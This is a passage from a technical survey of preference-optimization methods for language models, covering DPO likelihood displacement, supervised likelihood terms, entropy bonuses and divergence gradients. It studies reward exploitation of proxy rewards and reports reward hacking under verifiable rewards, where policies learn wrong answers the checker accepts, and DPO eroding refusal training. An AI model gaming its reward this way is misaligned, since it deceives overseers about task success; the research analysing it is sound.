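Matching a target distribution does not by itself limit reward exploitation, because the target already contains the proxy reward's errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as the log-likelihood in a Bayesian update. On this view, in the earlier three-response example with β = 0.5, the proxy's error of 3 is false evidence that multiplies the overrated response's weight by e^(3/0.5) ≈ 403. Correct inference from that evidence gives the response a probability of 72%, and a policy that matches the target exactly will also give it 72%, whichever divergence is minimized.

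A model that matches the target imperfectly may exploit the error less, but only by accident. For example, if it cannot distinguish the good response from the overrated one, their probabilities keep the reference policy's 9:1 ratio. If it cannot distinguish the common response from the overrated one, the ratio between those two stays at 90:1.

| Responses the model confuses | Divergence from target | Good | Overrated | True reward |
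|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 11.9% | 72.0% | 0.12 |
| Good and overrated | Forward KL | 75.5% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Good and overrated | Reverse KL | 49.5% | 5.5% | 0.50 |
| Common and overrated | Forward KL | 11.9% | 1.0% | 0.12 |
| Common and overrated | Reverse KL | 40.6% | 0.7% | 0.41 |

Both limited models exploit the error far less than the perfect one does, but a more capable model would exploit it more. Forward KL yields more true reward in one case and reverse KL in the other, so neither direction is generally safer.

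Few of the experiments test for reward exploitation. Khalifa et al. and Go et al. treated their constraints and classifiers as the goal itself, and DMPO relies on exact checks. Li et al. list learned rewards as an open problem.

On TL;DR, EXO trained on a reward model won 76.4% of comparisons when judged by the reward model but 64.0% when judged by GPT-4, a gap of 12 points. For generalized DPO, which fitted the reward model less closely, the two win rates were almost equal. This hints that part of what EXO gained from fitting the reward model more closely did not carry over to GPT-4, although two judges can disagree for other reasons. The gap is not overoptimization, because EXO still had the higher GPT-4 win rate.

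To limit exploitation, a developer has to change the target. They can raise β, or use the chi-squared solution as the target and train toward it with any of these divergences.

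## Supervised likelihood terms as regularizers

Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, can occur because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The loss falls whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one. A common remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π(y_w|x), which rises whenever the preferred response becomes less likely.

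### How preferred responses lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this likelihood displacement using a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

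The cause is that a language model scores each word by the inner product of the word's vector with the model's hidden state. DPO shifts the hidden state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The subtraction cancels the components the two vectors share, and the remainder can point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

A toy model with two features shows the effect. The first feature is 1 for "No" and "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The second is 0 for "No", 1 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training can change only the weights on these features. DPO doesn't change the first weight, because "No" and "Never" have the same value for that feature. It lowers the second weight, which makes "Never" less likely but "Yes" more likely. The table shows the probabilities once the odds of "No" against "Never" have grown 20-fold, with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the likelihood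 term.

| Word | Before training | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 15% | 98% |
| Never | 10% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Yes | 20% | 85% | 1% |

The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55 in both trained models. The models differ because the likelihood term raises the first weight, which separates both denials from "Yes".

Likelihood displacement can also undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Displacement is harmless when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred response that loses it, which Razin and colleagues think is often the case in general instruction training.

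A larger β does not remove the problem. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a model with a separate parameter for each response, trained on a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum when the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any nonzero probability, however small. This is true for every value of β, which only affects how fast training approaches that minimum.

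Some drops in likelihood are correct, though. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current model implies. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore lose probability if the model predicts 70%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, on real test data, DPO lowered the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses, although some individual responses gained.

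### How far the likelihood can fall

With a likelihood term of weight α, the loss is

L_DPO + α E[−log π(y_w|x)].

With this form, if training lowers the combined loss, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall by at most (log 2)/α, or about 0.69/α, because the DPO loss starts at log 2 and cannot go below zero. The geometric mean of their probabilities can therefore at most halve when α = 1, but could still fall by a factor of 10³⁰ when α = 0.01.

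In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern when they mapped the loss for one pair of responses with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.01 and 0.1, the loss behaved like plain DPO. At α = 1, it favored raising the probability of the preferred response, and at α = 10, it pulled the model far from the reference policy.

### Likelihood as forward KL

When the supervised responses come from the reference policy, the likelihood term is a forward KL penalty plus a constant. To see this, add and subtract log π_ref:

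E_ref[−log π(y)] = E_ref[log(π_ref(y)/π(y))] + E_ref[−log π_ref(y)] = KL(π_ref || π) + H(π_ref).

The entropy H(π_ref) does not depend on π, so the likelihood term and forward KL have the same gradient. Like forward KL, the likelihood term is therefore weak against inflated responses, because it limits the total probability that moves away from the data but not which unseen responses receive it.

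Most implementations use only the preferred responses. The identity still holds, but with the distribution of preferred responses, π_w, in place of π_ref. If the reference policy generated both responses in each pair, then

π_w(y) = 2 π_ref(y) P(y),

where P(y) is the chance that y beats a random response from the reference policy. The factor of 2 appears because y can be either member of the pair. Since P(y) cannot exceed 1, no response is more than twice as likely under π_w as under π_ref.

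This makes π_w a cautious target. In the earlier example, with accurate labels, π_w gives the common, good and overrated responses probabilities of 86.3%, 12.8% and 1.0%. If the labelers shared the proxy's error of 3, the overrated response would still get only 1.9%, compared with 72% under the reverse KL solution at β = 0.5. This caution also limits improvement. With accurate labels, imitating π_w raises the true reward only from 0.09 to 0.13.

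The factor-of-two limit no longer holds when other models wrote the responses. The term then pulls the policy toward those models, which may be far from the reference policy. Real datasets also tend to have only one preferred response per prompt, and a model can minimize the term by memorizing that response.

### A supervised term from an adversarial reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the likelihood term from a game. The policy tries to beat a baseline policy, π_base, while an adversary chooses the reward function r:

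max over π, min over r of η(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)) + L(r).

L(r) is the usual reward-model loss on the preference data, and η sets how much weight the adversary gives to the policy's score relative to this loss. The adversary chooses a reward that gives the policy a low score but still explains the comparisons. Where the data barely constrain the reward, it can lower the rewards of responses with almost no increase in L(r). In the game behind divergence penalties, the adversary's penalty comes from the divergence instead of the labels.

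Three steps turn the game into a training loss. First, let the adversary move before the policy, so the order becomes min over r, then max over π. The policy's best response to a given r is then the exponential solution π_r, and the problem reduces to

min over r of η E_base[−r(y) + β log Z_r] + L(r).

Next, write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in DPO. The normalizing constants cancel, L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and what remains is

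ηβ E_base[−log π(y)] + L_DPO,

up to a constant. This is DPO with a likelihood term on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They require a baseline that the data cover, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses.

They prove a guarantee for the original game, before the change of order. With η and β both proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs, the shortfall from any policy π′ is at most, up to a constant,

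[(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π′ || π_ref)] / √n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the reward range and N measures the size of the set of candidate rewards. C measures how well the data reveal reward differences between π′ and the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C² is at most the coverage coefficient for pairs with one response from each. Like the theorem for χPO, this one depends on coverage of a single policy and has a steep dependence on R: going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the required number of pairs by about 2.6 million.

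Liu and colleagues tested the practical version on two models of about 7 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates. The last row is a direct comparison that GPT-4 judged on 150 held-out prompts.

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
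| Direct comparison | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |

Preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. The gains in quality are consistent but small, and a win rate measured on 150 prompts has a standard error of about four percentage points. In a separate run with Gemma, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45.3% to 49.9%, while results on ARC-Challenge and basic programming problems hardly changed. Liu and colleagues tuned η but kept DPO's recommended β and learning rate, so a better-tuned DPO might close some of these gaps.

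### The convexity assumption

Letting the adversary move first can change the result of the game unless the set of candidate rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex set, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Their proof uses the earlier four-response example, where the data do not distinguish between two candidate rewards. The likelihood term does not distinguish between them either, because the two rare responses are equally likely under the reference policy. The method may therefore select the wrong candidate, regardless of the term's weight.

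In the original game, the policy moves first, so it cannot safely favor either rare response because the adversary would then choose the reward that makes that response worthless. If the adversary moves first, it must commit to one candidate reward, and the policy then exploits that choice.

The method can do as badly as plain DPO if the set of rewards doesn't include the average of the two original rewards. Adding the average fixes this. It gives each rare response a reward of 1/2, the same as the ordinary response. The adversary chooses the average because it fits the labels as well as the two original rewards do and lowers the rest of the loss. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, the resulting policy gives the ordinary response a probability of 99.8%, and its shortfall is almost zero.

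The counterexample has only two candidate rewards and an unlucky tie. A large network can represent far more rewards, probably including one close to the average in many cases, and the combined loss would then favor it. But nobody has shown that language models are flexible in the way the proof needs, so the likelihood term is best treated as a useful heuristic whose weight needs tuning.

### Iterative RPO

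The clearest gains are in mathematical reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call their method Iterative RPO. The R stands for "reasoning", and the method is separate from that of Liu and colleagues. Pang and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-Chat to generate 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They then formed up to ten preference pairs per problem, each matching a solution that had a correct final answer with one that had a wrong answer. They trained the model on the DPO loss plus a likelihood term for the correct solution, and repeated the process with the new model as both generator and reference policy.

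| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised, on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after supervised training on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The first-round methods all used the same generated solutions. The log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose when the likelihood term was added. Supervised training before DPO did not substitute for the term. Supervised training alone was not enough either, because it made the wrong solutions more likely along with the correct ones. Four rounds also raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 12.5% to 20.8%.

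*Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports a similar need for negative examples. Its loss combines supervised and DPO terms to steer a model away from misaligned answers during fine-tuning, and the supervised term alone did not work. The combination remains a standard way to train models for reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO teaches a model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but not necessarily to produce them, and gives settings for a common training library that weight both losses equally.

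### How heavy the term is

Equal weights can mean very different things. The combined loss pushes the log-probability of y_w upward with a factor of

βσ(−m) + α,

where m is the DPO margin. Cho and colleagues point out that at α = 1 and β = 0.1, the likelihood term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO. They warn that the supervised term then dominates, pulls the model away from the reference policy and increases the risk of overfitting.

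However, this calculation adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. Pang and colleagues also used α = 1 and β = 0.1, but they divided the likelihood term by the number of tokens. For a 200-token solution, this makes the term's factor 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05, and it overtakes DPO's only when the margin exceeds 2.9. The guarantee on falling likelihood weakens in the same proportion, allowing log-probability to fall by an average of 0.69 per token. The loss therefore doesn't ensure the rise in likelihood that Pang and colleagues observed in their experiments.

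Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which instead limits the influence of the rejected response. It replaces π(y_l) in the DPO loss with the mixture λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so making the rejected response less likely can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. If training on a single pair never raises this loss, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. They report better results in their own tests than with DPO or a likelihood term.

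### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(m − λβ max(0, −log u_w)),

where u_w is the preferred response's density ratio. As long as u_w is at least 1, this is ordinary DPO, so the penalty does not keep pulling the model toward the data the way a likelihood term does.

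With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, a pair's density ratios might fall to 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. Plain DPO would then push the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal factors of 0.044. DPO-Positive would push the preferred response up with a factor of 0.43 and the rejected one down with a factor of 0.07.

Because the penalty is inside the logistic function, a large enough margin can offset it. In this example, the loss returns to its starting value once the rejected response is a million times less likely than under the reference policy, even if the preferred response stays at a tenth of its reference probability. For a 200-token response, that requires a drop of only 7% per token. Cho and colleagues conclude that DPO-Positive, like DPO, can minimize its loss by eliminating the rejected response. A large margin cannot offset a separate likelihood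 term in this way, because the DPO loss cannot fall below zero.

### When higher likelihood does not help

Preventing a collapse in likelihood is different from maximizing it. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, using six settings for each. They tracked the likelihood of the preferred responses in a validation set, then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo.

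Win probability was usually highest at intermediate values of both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected ones. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. This does not prove that high likelihood itself lowered win probability, because a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line and the runs differed in more than likelihood.

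Shi and colleagues then tested four weights on the likelihood term at each of three values of β. The term had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood of the preferred responses, but could improve or worsen performance when it raised that likelihood. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering sets, while slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied answers and often a higher win probability.

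They suggest two signs that likelihood has fallen too far. One is that the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which rises at first during DPO training, starts to fall, often around when win probability peaks. The other is a drop in the total probability of those tokens, which makes stray words more likely. A developer could use either sign to decide when to stop training or adjust the weight of the likelihood term.

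These results are compatible with the gains in mathematics. In Iterative RPO, the preferred responses are the model's own correct solutions, so making them more likely directly serves the goal. For an open-ended request, copying the preferred response more closely is less clearly useful, because that response is one acceptable answer among many, often comes from another model, and was only preferred to one alternative.

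Better data can also make the term unnecessary. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response. A high score means that the two responses look alike to the model. On subsets of 512 pairs, those with the highest scores made preferred responses lose the most probability, and those with the lowest scores made them gain. Ranking pairs by how much their wording differed did not predict this.

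In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate again.

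## Entropy bonuses and separate control of diversity

A likelihood term keeps the responses in a dataset probable, whereas an entropy bonus rewards variety among responses of any kind. The reverse KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, along with a term that favors responses the reference policy often gives, and a single coefficient scales both. Several methods weight the two terms separately so that developers can control diversity on its own.

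### The two-weight optimum

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −E_π[log π(y|x)], is highest when all responses are equally likely. The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −E_π[log π_ref(y|x)], is high when the policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference policy. Reverse KL is the difference between them:

KL(π || π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

With a separate weight on each term, the objective becomes

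E_π[r] + τH(π) − βH(π, π_ref).

Setting τ = β restores the usual objective, and τ > β adds an entropy bonus of weight τ − β to it. (In this section τ is always the entropy weight.)

To find the best policy, let w(y) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/τ) exp(r(x, y)/τ), and let Z be the sum of w over all responses. The objective then equals

τ log Z − τ KL(π || w/Z),

so, by the same argument as for the exponential solution, the optimum is

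π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/τ) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z.

Raising τ alone weakens the effect of the reward and flattens the odds set by the reference policy. If two answers have equal rewards and the reference policy gives them odds of 9 to 1, reverse KL keeps those odds at every β. Setting τ = 2β reduces them to 3 to 1.

### Why the bonus can favor incoherent text

This example adds a million incoherent texts to the common, good and overrated responses in the earlier example. Each incoherent text has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 0 under both the proxy and the true reward. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 0.5.

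| τ | Common | Good | Overrated | All incoherent texts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 0.00002% | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 22.0% | 18.0% | 59.8% | 0.2% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 19.9% | 17.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 96.7% | 0.01 |

A small increase in τ helps because it weakens the exploitation of the overrated response. A larger increase severely harms the policy because the million incoherent texts together become too likely, even though none is ever more likely than the good response. Raising both weights to 1.5, which is equivalent to strengthening the KL penalty, keeps the total probability of incoherent text below one in a million and gives a true reward of 0.15.

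The example is generous to the bonus, since the proxy scores every incoherent text correctly. Real reward models are least reliable on such text.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the extreme case of β = 0, where the reference policy drops out. They first showed that DPO's derivation then gives the SimPO loss without its length normalization and fixed target margin. They then used the same objective for online training against a learned reward model, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summarization.

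At a learning rate where KL-penalized training worked well, all three models quickly overoptimized, regardless of the entropy coefficient. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at all six coefficients, even when that lower rate was halved, and never beat the model it started from.

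Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, while an entropy bonus gives a larger reward to responses the policy makes less likely. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimized and fell in the stable ones. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so low entropy does not reliably prevent it either. The experiments used only one random seed per setting and replaced the KL penalty instead of adding an entropy bonus to it. They provide evidence against dropping the reference, but less evidence about using a moderate τ while keeping β.

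### Soft preference learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep both weights. Solving the optimum for the reward, as in DPO, gives the loss

−E[log σ(τ log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The method, called soft preference learning (SPL), is motivated by disagreement among people. If 80% of labelers prefer one of two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, the odds of 4 to 1 imply a reward gap of log 4. At τ = β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. At τ = 1, it gives the majority's choice 80% of the time, which matches the population only if the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. Labelers disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic HH, and much of that may be noise, in which case some sharpening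 is useful.

The obvious alternative is to train with ordinary DPO and sample at a higher temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales. SPL's optimum does the same to whole responses, with T = τ/β. Slocum and colleagues compared the two on Mistral-7B-Instruct tuned on Anthropic HH, with β = 0.1 and τ/β from 1 to 11. They had three measures of quality:

- win rate against GPT-4's answers on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark
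- average score from a reward model trained on the same preference data
- cross-entropy to the reference policy.

To measure diversity, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them on logical disagreement, variety of content and the distance between text embeddings, with GPT-4o mini judging the first two. SPL gave a better tradeoff than a higher sampling temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Filters that discard unlikely tokens before sampling narrowed SPL's advantage, and it beat every sampling method in six of the nine pairings. At a temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories contained many non-words. SPL's quality also fell as τ grew, but its output never became mostly nonsense.

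Slocum and colleagues attribute this advantage to whole-response scaling, which preserves the order of responses by probability. That cannot fully explain it, because the exact optimum can still give most of the probability to bad responses, as the table above shows, and can do so faster than token-level scaling. Suppose a policy picks between two openings with equal probability, one with a single continuation and the other with 100 equally likely ones. Token-level scaling leaves the openings at 50% each, whereas whole-response scaling with T = 2 gives the second one 91%. The exact optimum therefore raises the probability of incoherent openings if they lead to unpredictable text.

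A likelier reason is that SPL doesn't compute entropy. Its loss uses only pairs from the dataset, which are mostly coherent, so it evens out the probabilities of such responses without directly affecting the probability of gibberish. Online training with an explicit entropy bonus can directly make gibberish more likely.

The extra variety helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. In a separate experiment with a Mistral-7B model, DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. It also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers.

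### H-DPO

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) arrived at the same loss with the opposite aim. Their method, H-DPO, mostly sets τ below β to make the policy sharper. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with three seeds. The scores below are percentages for mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval).

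| τ/β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.48 | 0.29 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.7 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 0.0 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
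| 0.8 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The weight controls diversity as intended, and slightly less diversity improved every score, though the differences on GSM8K are within the noise. Diversity also depends on the sampling temperature. On MMLU-Pro, models with a smaller τ, which makes the policy sharper, lost less accuracy at high temperatures. Sampled at a higher temperature than DPO, they gave more varied answers at the same accuracy.

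On GSM8K, a smaller τ also tended to do better when only one of several attempts had to be correct. On HumanEval, τ = 1.1β did better once the model had more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues suggest this is because coding problems allow more kinds of correct answer. They recommend training a model with ordinary DPO first and varying its sampling temperature, then setting τ below β if a lower temperature helps and above β if it hurts.

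Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later applied the two-weight loss to coding agents on a larger scale in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*. They sum the loss over an agent's turns and treat attempts that pass unit tests as preferred to attempts that fail. They tested models of up to 106 billion parameters and report clear gains over DPO when the agent makes several attempts in parallel. Their 30-billion-parameter model ranked first among open-weight models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, though a selector that picks the best attempt contributed to that rank. Yu and colleagues describe the objective as promoting diversity among correct solutions, but the formula moves the odds between any two solutions with equal rewards closer to even, including two wrong ones.

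### Entropy per token in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. The model's entropy tends to fall during this training, so developers often add a bonus for the entropy of each next-token distribution. The expected sum of these entropies over a response equals the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses, but most training code averages them over tokens instead. If a model picks one of two proofs with equal probability and then writes 1,000 predictable tokens, the response entropy is 0.69 nats and the token average is about 0.0007. Both values would be the same if the model were choosing between two synonyms instead of two proofs.

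*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates variety in solution methods from variety in wording, and correct answers from incorrect ones. A fall in total entropy may mean the policy has stopped making certain mistakes or that it has lost correct methods. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise notes that neither response entropy nor token entropy shows whether the likely answers are right.

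*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) explains why a plain entropy bonus does little for language models even though it works well in games and robotics. The uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary maximizes the bonus, but almost every token is wrong at almost every step. If only one response of L tokens is optimal, the bonus can add as much as λL log V to the bound on lost reward, where λ is its coefficient and V is the vocabulary size. With λ = 0.002, L = 1,000 and V = 100,000, this term is 23, while a correct answer earns a reward of only 1. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was.

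Shen's remedy, AEnt, drops the least likely quarter or third of the tokens and computes entropy over the rest. It also raises the entropy bonus coefficient when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers the coefficient when entropy rises above it.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lp-Reg, a more selective method for keeping unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can open a new line of reasoning, without promoting unlikely words that make no sense in context. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 90% and "wait" with 5%, and thousands of others share the remainder. Lp-Reg removes every token less than 2% as likely as the top one and rescales the rest, which leaves "so" at 94.7% and "wait" at 5.3%. A forward KL penalty toward this filtered distribution then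 keeps "wait" from vanishing. The penalty applies only when the sampled token is among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, has survived the filter and belongs to an answer that training is making less likely.

The next table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The two papers used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with plain bonus | GRPO with selective method |
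|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% (AEnt) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% (AEnt) |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% (Lp-Reg) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.6% | 23.3% | 52.5% (Lp-Reg) |

The plain entropy bonus barely helped the small models and harmed the larger ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues tried only one coefficient, 0.002, so a smaller bonus might have done less harm. Both papers also report each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the scores. The Lp-Reg ablations are more informative about the cause. Without the filter, entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed, and applying the penalty to the highest-entropy positions instead did not help.

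High entropy is a poor sign that a model is choosing between plausible tokens. If one token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the gap between the top two probabilities to identify important tokens, and reports gains of 6.6 and 4.8 points on two small models.

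Other methods leave out the bonus and adjust the updates that change entropy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) shows that reinforcing good answers mostly lowers entropy and suppressing bad ones mostly raises it. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) predicts whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and reweights the updates accordingly. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that methods have achieved strong results both with and without explicit bonuses.

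### Checked answers and learned rewards

Whether more entropy helps also depends on the task. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) subtract γ log π_ref from the reward, which amounts to lowering the cross-entropy weight from β to β − γ while keeping the entropy weight at β. This helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on MATH500, where problems have few solutions. Reversing the sign had the opposite effect on both. They therefore give the bonus only to correct answers, and report better accuracy both on a single attempt and over several, for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

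That solution requires knowing which answers are correct. With a learned reward, the same rule gives its largest bonus to rare responses that the proxy wrongly marks as correct. In the original three-response example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, treating every response with a positive proxy reward as correct raises the overrated response's share from 72% to 93%. Success in RLVR is therefore weak evidence that an entropy bonus is safe with an imperfect reward model.

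*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking under verifiable rewards, where a policy learns wrong answers that the automatic check accepts. Early in training, learning shared across prompts suppressed the hacking. A strong KL penalty removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the policy close to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the check accepts. A penalty toward the reference policy helps only where that policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

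## Using other divergences in reinforcement learning

A DPO-style loss contains the link function explicitly, so an engineer can change the divergence by changing one formula. PPO and GRPO estimate the penalty from responses the policy generates during training. With these methods, an engineer who changes the divergence must also change the estimate, choose whether to put it in the reward or the loss, and check that training follows the gradient of the intended penalty. The check is needed because common implementations get the gradient wrong even for reverse KL.

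### Reward or loss

An f-divergence is an average of f(u) over reference responses, which equals an average of f(u)/u over the policy's own responses. For reverse KL, f(u)/u is log u, the term that PPO traditionally subtracts from the reward. The gradient, however, is

∇D_f = E_π[f'(u) ∇log π(y|x)],

so each sample should contribute f'(u), not f(u)/u.

Putting the penalty in only the reward or only the loss gives part of this gradient. Training treats a penalty in the reward as a fixed number, so it makes heavily penalized samples less likely but leaves out how the penalty changes with the policy. If the penalty is in the loss, training differentiates it but leaves out the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. The correct gradient is the sum of the two parts. For log u, the part from the loss averages to zero, so putting the penalty in the reward is enough.

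The next table shows the contribution of a sample that tuning has made ten times less likely (u = 0.1). Negative contributions push its probability back up, and positive ones push it down further. Both k1 and k3 are estimates of reverse KL. The first is log u, and the second adds the correction 1/u − 1. This correction averages to zero under the policy, so the two estimates have the same average, but k3 is usually less noisy. The last three rows include the same kind of correction, which Wang and colleagues use in their PPO code.

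| Penalty | In the reward | In the loss | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, k1 | −2.3 | No average effect | −2.3 |
| Reverse KL, k3 | 6.7 | −9.0 | −2.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.3 | −6.0 | −1.7 |
| Forward KL | 14.0 | −23.0 | −9.0 |
| Chi-squared | 4.05 | −4.95 | −0.9 |

Every penalty except k1 has the wrong sign when placed in the reward. For any divergence, this can be fixed by multiplying log π by f'(u) in the loss and holding f'(u) fixed during differentiation. For chi-squared, differentiating u − 1 − log u gives the same gradient.

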